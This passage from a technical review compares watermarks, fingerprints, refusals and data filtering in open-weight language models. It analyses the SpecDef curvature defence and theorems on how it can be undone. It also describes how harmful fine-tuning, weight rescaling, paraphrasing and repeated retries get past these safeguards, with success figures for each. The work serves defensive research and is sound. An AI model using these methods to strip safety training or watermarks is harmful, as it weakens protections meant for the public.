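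Rosati and colleagues call $k$ a lower bound on the number of steps, but their proof shows that $k$ steps are enough. With a learning rate of $1/L$, each step lowers the loss by at least $\epsilon^2/2L$ while the gradient is larger than $\epsilon$. On the way to $\theta_*$, the loss can fall by at most $L\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2/2$. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives $k$, so training takes at most $k$ steps and may well take fewer.

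If a model has a single weight $x$ and the loss $Lx^2/2$, an attacker can finish much sooner than the formula implies, because one step with a learning rate of $1/L$ brings $x$ exactly to zero, however large $L$ is. High curvature slows training only if it is uneven. With two weights and the loss $(Lx^2 + y^2)/2$, the steep direction still limits the learning rate to about $1/L$, so each step shrinks $y$ by only a fraction $1/L$. Reducing $y$ to 1% of its starting value takes 44 steps when $L$ is 10 and 459 when $L$ is 100. The attacker therefore needs about ten times as many steps when the curvature is ten times higher, while the formula implies a hundred times as many.

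The formula therefore doesn't guarantee that raising the curvature will delay anyone. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does in practice.

### Same outputs, unstable training

SpecDef (spectral deformation), the method Rosati and colleagues propose, raises the curvature without changing what the model computes. For example, in the two-weight model used earlier to explain simulated attacks, one step from $a=1, b=0$ with a learning rate of 0.25 lowered the attacker's loss, $(1-ab)^2$, from 1 to 0.25. If the developer first multiplies $a$ by 1,000 and divides $b$ by 1,000, the product is still zero, so the model behaves as before. But a step with the same learning rate now moves $b$ to 500 and raises the loss to about 250 billion.

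An attacker could avoid this by making the learning rate a million times smaller, which in this tiny model brings the loss down to 0.25 again. In a real model, the other weights still need steps of normal size, and rounding erases very small changes. Rosati and colleagues note that many language models learn nothing at learning rates below 0.000001. SpecDef is designed to make training diverge at every rate above that level.

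In the main experiments, the researchers multiplied the 25 largest singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs) in each of five layers by a number α. They added an extra layer after each one to cancel the effect on the output. They then fine-tuned the models on harmful material until the score on the attacker's task passed 60% or the model's perplexity doubled, and counted doubled perplexity as a success for the defence. The table shows average final scores over repeated runs, with the number of steps.

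| Model, task and learning rate | No SpecDef | α = 1,000 | α = 10,000 | α = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, relearning biology, 0.00001 | 66% (26 steps) | 24% (16) | 22% (10) | 20% (10) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answers, 0.00001 | 65% (63) | 62% (13) | 27% (10) | 3% (10) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answers, 0.000001 | 62% (293) | 67% (33) | 62% (13) | 4% (10) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, LoRA, 0.0001 | 61% (580) | 67% (16) | 26% (10) | not reported |

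With α at a million, every run on Llama collapsed within about ten steps. None of the older defences that Rosati and colleagues tested for relearning did as well. Lower values of α were much less reliable. At α = 10,000 and the higher learning rate, an average of 27% of Llama's answers were harmful, but the three runs varied so much that the model probably still gave mostly harmful answers in one of them.

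Too small an α can even help the attacker. With α = 1,000, GPT-OSS-20B passed 60% after 16 steps instead of 580, because larger gradients change the model more per step if training doesn't diverge. Perplexity had doubled in at least one of these runs, but the models could still do the attacker's task, scoring 67% on average.

Rosati and colleagues tried three optimisers that adapt to curvature, which might be expected to get around SpecDef. The most successful, Muon, also benefited from a small α. At one learning rate, it needed 316 steps without SpecDef and 140 with α = 1,000. All Muon runs collapsed at α = 100,000.

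SpecDef barely affects a model that nobody modifies. Even with α at a billion, no benchmark score changed by more than one point. Treating ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B took less than 15 seconds. But SpecDef also prevents harmless fine-tuning, so a hospital couldn't train the model on its records. Rosati and colleagues found that quantization immediately made the treated models numerically unstable, so a hobbyist couldn't quantize one to run it on a laptop. They suggest that future versions might raise the curvature only for particular kinds of data, which would leave other fine-tuning possible.

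### The cost of undoing it

Rosati and colleagues also prove a limit on their own approach. If the largest singular value in any of a network's $n$ weight matrices is $M$, an informed attacker can reduce it to

$$M^{1/k}$$

by adding at most $(k-1)n$ layers, without changing the model's outputs. Lower singular values allow normal learning rates again. The cost grows linearly with $k$ and with the number of layers, while the benefit to the attacker grows much faster. If the developer has raised $M$ to a million, $k = 3$ brings it down to 100. Against a developer who has raised it to a trillion, the attacker needs $k = 6$. Squaring the obstacle only about doubles the cost of removing it.

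A companion theorem shows why developers can't get around this limit by raising the curvature in some other way. It applies to networks that alternate weight matrices with simple functions, provided that the size of the inputs and the slopes and curvature of those functions are limited. In such a network, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit, and the attacker can change those too. Rosati and colleagues argue that the result extends to common modern architectures under mild further conditions.

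Rosati and colleagues measured the resources needed to overcome SpecDef in SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small chat model whose refusals normally disappear within ten steps of harmful fine-tuning. With SpecDef in every layer, restoring normal training took about four times as many parameters at α = 100,000, six times as many at a million and ten times as many at ten million. Enlarging a model from 0.88 to 4.99 billion parameters increased the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds and memory use from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes. They expect these requirements to deter only attackers with little skill or money.

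These figures are for a general attack on this kind of defence. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that SpecDef in its present form is easier to undo, because it doesn't hide the layers it adds. Like the formula for training time, the theorem gives a sufficient condition for the attack to succeed, but leaves open whether a less demanding attack would also work.

Rosati and colleagues conclude that any method that lengthens harmful training is open to this attack. Their proof covers only methods that raise curvature, and they dismiss the alternatives, which include most existing defences, by argument rather than proof. When they examined earlier methods, they found no significant change in the singular values. These methods seem instead to place the model where the loss on harmful data is nearly flat, so that gradients are small. The same paper found that ordinary fine-tuning at various learning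 rates defeats those defences, but the theorem doesn't explain why. It also doesn't account for the cost of obtaining harmful training data. Nor does it directly address methods such as SEAM, which try to make harmful training destroy a model's other abilities, because restoring a normal learning rate doesn't remove the conflict between harmful training and those abilities.

### Why missing information is no guarantee

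Rosati and colleagues show in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a model can contain no information about a harmful task and still relearn it quickly. Their counterexample resembles the two-weight model, whose output is zero both at $a=1, b=0$ and at $a=0, b=0$, so neither setting reveals anything about the right answers. Yet one training step from the first setting can teach the model the whole task, while from the second it never learns.

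They then tested the models from *Deep Ignorance*, whose developers had filtered biology out of the training data. They rescaled part of each model, which changes how fast it learns but not its outputs, and trained each model for 293 steps on WMDP-Bio questions. The table shows average accuracy over three runs.

| Model | Questions used in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original scale | 68.9% | 60.0% |
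| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered, original scale | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The rescaled filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one on the questions it was trained on. The slowed unfiltered model did slightly worse than the filtered one on new questions, even though its training data had included all the biology. Rosati and colleagues take this as a sign that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance of its own.

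The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Accuracy on practised questions partly measures memorisation. On new questions the faster filtered model was still six points behind, though with three runs the gap could be due to chance. An attacker could also speed up the unfiltered model, so the fairest comparison would use each model's fastest scale. The experiment also used test questions, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used scientific papers. It does establish that learning speed in one test is a poor measure of how much a model knows.

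A guarantee would have to limit the progress of every allowed attack at every step, including attacks that begin by rescaling the model. Nobody has proved such a limit for a large language model.

### When a watermark is provably hard to remove

One theorem about watermarks favours the developer. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) analyses Unremovable, the watermark that adds a fixed random number to each token's logit. If the vocabulary has $n$ tokens and the random numbers have standard deviation σ, they form a vector of length about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. Someone who knew this vector could remove the watermark by subtracting it, which is a change of the same length.

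An attacker who doesn't know the noise has to guess a direction. A guess of length $d$ typically overlaps with the noise by only about $\sigma d$, and cancelling the watermark takes an overlap of about $\sigma^2 n$. The change must therefore have a length of roughly

$$d \approx \sigma n$$

which is $\sqrt{n}$ times the length of the noise, or 224 times for a vocabulary of 50,000. (The exact theorem allows for lucky guesses and gives a slightly smaller factor.) Such a large change ruins the model's text.

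The proof assumes that the attacker's best guess about the original model is the watermarked one, with equal uncertainty in every direction. For detection from text, it also assumes that the attacker changes only these added numbers and that the text contains enough different tokens and enough freedom in the choice of words. At σ = 0.3, a realistic setting, the guarantee is meaningless for texts with fewer than about 125 distinct tokens, and most texts in the paper's experiments had fewer than 100.

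Christ and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-6.7B by adding further random noise to the watermarked model. With a strong watermark and noise twice as large, the quality rating fell to 0 out of 100, compared with about 60 for unmarked text. The detector still caught at least half the texts.

Real attackers know more than the theorem assumes. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that prominent open-weight models have no such component, so an attacker knows that the original numbers are all zero. Ordinary fine-tuning also brings in outside knowledge, because human writing provides examples of unmarked text. That explains how fine-tuning on web text could weaken Unremovable so quickly on Llama-2-7B without contradicting the theorem.

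### When a watermark is provably removable

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. A watermark is strong if nobody with limited computing power can erase it without noticeably lowering quality, and weak if it withstands only a specified set of changes, such as a limited number of edits. The result holds even if the attacker doesn't have the key or know how the watermark works.

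The attacker must be able to judge whether a text is as good an answer as the original, and to make random changes that have a fair chance of keeping a text's quality. Repeating these changes must also lead, within a reasonable time, to a good answer that no longer depends on the original. The conclusion then follows from the false positive rate. If a detector flags 1% of unmarked texts, about 99% of good answers that have nothing to do with the watermark will pass. The new answer needn't mean the same as the original, so a different essay that would earn the same grade is good enough.

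Zhang and colleagues tested this attack on three watermarks on Llama-2-7B. For one of them, KGW, the average detection score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, just below the threshold for a 5% false positive rate. GPT-4 rated the altered text slightly lower in quality, by 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about what the attacker knows. Christ and colleagues' attacker learns about good text only from the marked model, whereas Zhang and colleagues' attacker can recognise good text independently. Christ and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues' impossibility result as a reason for limiting their attacker's knowledge. The theorems also cover attacks on different targets, since Christ and colleagues' attacker changes the model once, while Zhang and colleagues' attacker has to work on each text separately.

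Researchers dispute how far the impossibility result applies in practice. Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues tested its assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025), using texts by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In all 4,555 tests, language models could tell which of two starting texts an altered text came from, even after as many as 1,000 small changes. The best automatic judge of quality reached an accuracy score of only 77%. Attacks removed the watermark from 26% of texts, or about 10% after people rejected the texts whose quality had suffered.

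An attacker doesn't need to pass the tracing test, because a text can lose its watermark while its plot stays recognisable. The 10% figure is more informative, but it depends on the tools available at the time. Zhang and colleagues expected both assumptions to become easier to meet as models improve, and someone with an open-weight model can already use it to judge and write text well.

### Attackers who have nothing to remove

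No watermark or safeguard restrains someone who can train a comparable model without it. Any theorem guaranteeing that such a protection holds must therefore exclude this attacker. Christ and colleagues do so explicitly, and Rosati and colleagues exclude anyone with the resources to train from scratch or distill the model.

Few people can afford to train a leading model, but they don't have to. If another open-weight model is about as capable and has weaker safeguards, they can use that one. The protection that a safeguard gives the world is therefore at most

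$$\min(\text{cost of removing it},\; \text{cost of the best substitute})$$

When OpenAI compared its harmfully fine-tuned gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, it in effect estimated how much an attacker would gain by fine-tuning gpt-oss instead of using an existing model. Even perfect resistance to harmful fine-tuning would have added little protection in biology tasks where existing models already did about as well. Such resistance matters most for a model that is well ahead of every alternative, and it matters less as others catch up.

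### Locks that replace open weights

Rosati and colleagues suggest that real security may have to come from hardware attestation, functional encryption or model compilation. They propose these as future work and do not test any of them.

With hardware attestation, a chip proves to the developer what software it is running. The developer could publish encrypted weights that only approved chips and programs can unlock, and the approved programs could block training. This limits access to the weights rather than the speed of training, so the theorem about curvature doesn't apply. But the protection has to work on every user's chip, because if one person extracts the weights, copies can spread freely.

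Functional encryption would let a user compute a chosen result from encrypted data and learn nothing else about the data. In principle, people could run a model without seeing its weights. The encryption would have to cover the billions of calculations behind each token, and Rosati and colleagues do not estimate how much computation that would take. Compilation would turn the model into a program that is easy to run and hard to alter. It would hide the weights less completely than functional encryption, and its security would depend on how hard it is to reconstruct them from the program.

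Each of these would give up part of what makes a model open-weight, because users could no longer change it freely. Researchers would lose the access they need to study its internals, and companies could adapt it only in ways the developer had foreseen. Users would still have access to the model's outputs, so they could try to get around its refusals with prompts or train another model on its answers.

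A company can get similar control more simply by keeping the weights on its own computers, but this doesn't solve the problem if customers are allowed to fine-tune the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than $0.20, compromised the safety training of one of its closed models. It concludes that restrictions on publishing weights do not fix the underlying weakness. However, a company that hosts the model can inspect the training data, test the result and cut off a customer, none of which is possible once the weights have been downloaded.

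Casper and colleagues also discuss staged release, in which a developer first offers limited access and watches for unexpected uses. At that stage, the developer can still improve the safeguards or decide not to publish the weights.

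## How do the results for watermarks and for safeguards compare?

Researchers have mostly tested watermarks and safeguards separately, on different models and with different methods. The table below compares the verdicts. In it, "merging" means merging with a model that lacks the property, and "absent knowledge" means knowledge that the developer filtered out of the training data. A dagger (†) marks a verdict based on few tests, or on tests that differ too much from the others in the column to compare closely. A question mark means that the verdict is an inference because direct measurements seem to be missing.

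| Property | Compression | Merging | Harmless fine-tuning | Deliberate removal | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Mostly survives | Fades as the other model's share grows | Fades, most in the new domain | Fails † | Leaves a trace if the rule is simple |
| Keyed fingerprint | Usually survives † | Often survives † | The best survive | Fails against attackers who know the method | Rarely passes on † |
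| Refusals | Shift in either direction † | Fade as the other model's share grows † | Weaken, by widely varying amounts | Fail | Mostly lost unless the training data includes them |
| Absent knowledge | Should survive (?) | Knowledge may return in part (?) | Survives | Lasts longer, then fails † | Depends on the student's starting weights (?) |

Rounding or deleting weights adds no facts, so a filtered model should still lack the filtered-out knowledge after someone compresses it. Merging is a smaller risk than the table suggests, because people normally merge related models, and models related to a filtered one also lack that knowledge unless someone has trained it into them. The last row doesn't cover unlearned knowledge, which is much less secure.

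### Compressed and merged models

Quantization can make a model refuse more often or less often. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) compares 4-bit models with their 16-bit originals. The 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer harmful requests but also refused more harmless jailbreak-style prompts. Two Qwen models became slightly more compliant, and each also refused fewer prompts from one of two harmless sets. Quantization may therefore change how readily a model refuses overall, without affecting its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work with the same mixed result.

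The results for watermarks are clearer, though they depend on the quantization method. At a false positive rate of 1%, Xue and colleagues detected 92% of OpenMark's texts before quantization and between 77% and 91% afterwards. The lowest figure after quantization came from an 8-bit method and the highest from a 4-bit one, so using more bits doesn't guarantee better detection.

*Have You Merged My Model?* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2024) measured both refusals and ownership marks in models made by merging Llama-2-7B-Chat with WizardMath-7B, a mathematics model built on the same base. The table shows the share of 50 forbidden questions that the merged models refused, next to the detection rates that Gloaguen and colleagues found for distilled KGW, the green-list watermark.

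| Share of the other model | Refusals, plain average | Refusals, TIES merge | Watermark, spherical interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 30% | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 100% | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

Under plain averaging, refusals faded about as much as the watermark did. When the other model made up 70% of the average, both had lost more than 85% of the difference from a model without the property. TIES preserved refusals far better than plain averaging. It also preserved the distilled KGW watermark far better on a newer Llama model. The comparison is rough because a refusal rate near 50% has a standard error of seven percentage points with 50 questions, and because Cong and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical phrases.

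Cong and colleagues also planted two ownership marks in Llama-2-7B-Chat before merging it. The first makes the model write a fixed sentence announcing the mark. They call it a watermark, but it works more like a fingerprint. The second is a fingerprint with secret inputs. Before merging, the planted responses appeared in 98% and 100% of tests. In merged models that still did well at both refusing and mathematics, the first appeared in fewer than half of the tests and the second in more than half. The first mark is an exception to the rule about compression, because its designers made it disappear when someone quantizes the model.

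Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, merged Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the chat model Qwen3-1.7B. Their fingerprint perfectly separated the merged model from unrelated models at every mixing ratio they tried. But Qwen's developers had made the chat model from the base model, so the chat model may already have shared part of the fingerprint.

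### Which training text contradicts which property

Compression generally damages a property less than training does, because training on text that contradicts the property pushes consistently against it and compression errors don't. The four properties differ in how common such text is.

Nearly all human writing contradicts a watermark. Less text contradicts a model's refusals. The clearest examples are harmful requests with helpful answers, but ordinary instructions answered promptly also seem to count to some extent. Only material on the missing subject contradicts absent knowledge, and hardly any public text contradicts a fingerprint.

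Fine-tuning usually has the strongest effect in the domain of the new data. For example, fine-tuning on German text weakened one watermark most in German. Refusals fit this pattern less well, because refusal rates can drop sharply after fine-tuning on data that contains no harmful requests.

Wu and colleagues' distillation result may be another case of the domain effect. They trained Llama-2-7B on Mistral-7B's answers to 2,472 multiple-choice questions. The chance that the student outscored an unrelated model on Mistral's fingerprint rose from 0.31 to 0.88. The fingerprint consists of altered multiple-choice questions, so the student had trained on the same kind of text. A student trained on Mistral's essays might inherit much less of the fingerprint.

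The results for filtering and some of the GPT-2 watermark tests suggest that properties present from pretraining tend to last longer. But properties introduced earlier usually also get more training, and few experiments separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

### How much protection does a secret give?

Someone trying to remove a model's refusals can immediately check whether a change worked by asking a harmful question, but someone trying to remove a watermark can't check, because only the holder of the key can measure how much is left. Xue and colleagues assume that the developer also keeps the original, unmarked model private, since comparing the two models would reveal a lot about the watermark.

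Wu and colleagues tested the value of secrecy by revealing part of the secret, which is a list of 20 altered questions per model. Their method takes ordinary multiple-choice questions and searches for added text that makes the model switch to an answer it would otherwise be very unlikely to give. It does not plant anything in the model. Models derived from the same source often switch in the same way, and unrelated models do so less often.

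The simulated attacker had half of this list and used LoRA to train the model back to normal answers. With enough training, all the leaked questions stopped working. At least 70% of the secret questions still worked in the version that scattered the added text over four places in each question, and at least 80% in the version that used eight. A simpler version that kept the added text in one block lost about 40% of its secret questions, compared with 17% to 18% for the scattered versions. The attacker could train only against the leaked questions, and this only partly affected the secret ones.

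But an attacker can erase a watermark without the key, either by fine-tuning the model on ordinary text or by rewording its output. Xue and colleagues detected 32% of OpenMark's texts at a 1% false positive rate after Qwen3.5-9B had paraphrased them once, and 17% after three rounds. With fingerprints, the weakness is that an attacker may know the method even without knowing the key. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, designed attacks for ten recent fingerprinting schemes and bypassed all ten while keeping the models useful.

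Keeping a watermark detector secret also has a drawback, because a school or newspaper can't check a text unless the developer runs the test or shares the detector. Sharing it gives attackers the feedback they lacked. Refusals can't be kept secret, because they only work if the user sees them. With filtering, the missing material is a little like a watermark's key, because an attacker can easily see that the model doesn't know a subject but still has to find the right text to teach it.

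### Half a watermark and half a refusal

A weakened watermark can still be useful if the text is long enough. If $e$ is the share of green tokens beyond the share γ expected by chance, the KGW detection score for a text of $T$ tokens is

$$z = \frac{e\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

With $e = 0.25$ and γ = 0.25, a text of 200 tokens scores about 8.2. If fine-tuning cuts the excess to a quarter of that value, a text of the same length scores about 2.0. Because $z$ grows with the square root of $T$, restoring the old score takes $4^2 = 16$ times as many tokens, or 3,200. Reaching a strict threshold of $z = 4$ takes only about 770 tokens, or a page or two of text.

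This works only if the whole text comes from the model and some signal remains in its domain. Pooling many short texts, such as the posts of one account, also magnifies small errors in the test. Suppose a person's own writing contains 26% green tokens instead of the expected 25%. The difference is harmless in a short text, but over 50,000 tokens it produces a z-score of 5.2, and the person would be falsely accused of using the model.

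Fingerprints can also still work when partly damaged. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, models derived from Qwen3-1.7B gave the marked answer to 68% of the altered questions on average, compared with 10% for unrelated models. If the answers are independent, an unrelated model with that 10% rate would give ten or more marked answers out of 20 about seven times in a million. The gap was much smaller for Llama-3-8B, where derived models averaged 45% and unrelated ones 29%.

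A refusal is different because a single full answer can give the user everything. If a model refuses a certain request 90% of the time and each try is independent, the chance of at least one answer in 20 tries is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

That holds for one request with a fixed refusal rate. It overstates the risk when 90% is an average over many requests, since a model may always refuse most of them and always answer a few. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sampled 20 answers to each of 876 harmful prompts from four models at various settings. For 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model tested, a judge model gave different verdicts on answers to the same prompt.

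Qwen3-8B refused in 92.5% of all its answers. At most about 35% of the prompts produced at least one answer that wasn't a full refusal, since 27.7% got mixed verdicts and no more than 7.5% can have produced no refusals at all. If every try had been an independent draw at the overall refusal rate, that figure would have been 79%. Repeated tries help most with borderline requests. Llama-3.1-8B was inconsistent on 89% of the prompts about copyrighted text and on none of the 15 about self-harm. Even so, safeguards that fail on as many as one in three prompts are poor protection against someone who can keep retrying.

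Partial knowledge lies between these cases. If a task requires ten facts and a model has a 60% chance of having relearned each one, independently of the others, the chance that it has relearned all ten is only 0.6%. The gaps matter less to a user who can spot the missing facts and look them up, so the remaining protection depends on the user's skill as well as on the model.

In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) describe a direction in a model's internal state that can show where the model came from even when it no longer reliably produces refusals. They calculate this fingerprint by subtracting the model's average internal state on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. They then compare models by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. Quantized models had a similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 with their originals, and merged models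 0.67 to 0.79. In two models whose safety training someone had broken, it fell to about 0.5, still well above unrelated models, which stayed below 0.1. Checking the fingerprint requires access to the weights, and Xu and Sheng haven't tested it against someone who deliberately tries to change it.

### Two standards of testing

Watermark researchers mostly study what happens in ordinary use. Gloaguen and colleagues surveyed the literature and the trending models on Hugging Face to pick the most prominent kinds of modification, then tested each at fixed settings. They left out reinforcement learning because few people use it on open-weight models, and they also left out pruning methods that need further training. Safeguard researchers increasingly study the worst case. In TamperBench, for instance, each search covered 40 settings, and Hossain and colleagues reported only the most harmful model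 that was still useful.

These standards can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. Distilled KGW has an average detection rate of 0.77 at a 5% false positive rate across all 24 of Gloaguen and colleagues' modifications. Its worst result is 0.04, from a merge with 90% of the original model. An outsider can't make that merge if the developer never published the original. Without the merges, though, its worst result is still only 0.22, and the worst results for the other three watermarks range from 0.09 to 0.29. A search like the one in TamperBench would probably bring all four detection rates close to the 0.05 expected by chance.

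Such a search would be somewhat unfair to watermarks, because the tester would use the key to pick the most successful of the 40 trials, and a real attacker has no key. In a fairer test, the attacker would choose a modification using only public information, such as the model's general ability, and the tester would measure the watermark once at the end. This test would still be hard for watermarks to pass, because an attacker who knows that ordinary text erases them can train on a lot of it.

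Safeguards can look much stronger than they are when tested at a single fixed setting. Rosati and colleagues tried to restore dangerous biology knowledge in nine models with different defences. At a learning rate of 0.000001, seven of them stayed below 60% accuracy through all 510 steps in every run. At 0.000008, all nine passed 60% within 90 steps on average. RMU, for example, lasted all 510 steps at the lower rate but failed after 33 at the higher one.

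Worst-case results exaggerate the risk from harmless fine-tuning. A test of ordinary use would probably show that refusals survive some common kinds of fine-tuning but not others, and that knowledge filtered out of the original training data stays absent unless the new data covers it.

The fields also control for utility differently. Most watermark studies use perplexity, while TamperBench limits how much MMLU-Pro accuracy a model can lose. Raising that limit from 10% to 20% let the attacks do more harm, especially in two small Qwen models. MMLU-Pro seems to be a fair stand-in for general ability here, since when its score fell by at least 10%, scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions fell by as much in 79% to 89% of cases.

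No published study appears to have put watermarks and safeguards through both kinds of test. Cong and colleagues come closest, but they merged models at fixed ratios and didn't search for the most damaging merge. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) covers both subjects, but it examines whether adding a watermark makes a model less safe or truthful, not whether either property survives later changes. TamperBench has been applied only to refusals so far, though Hossain and colleagues say it could also evaluate models that lack dangerous knowledge.
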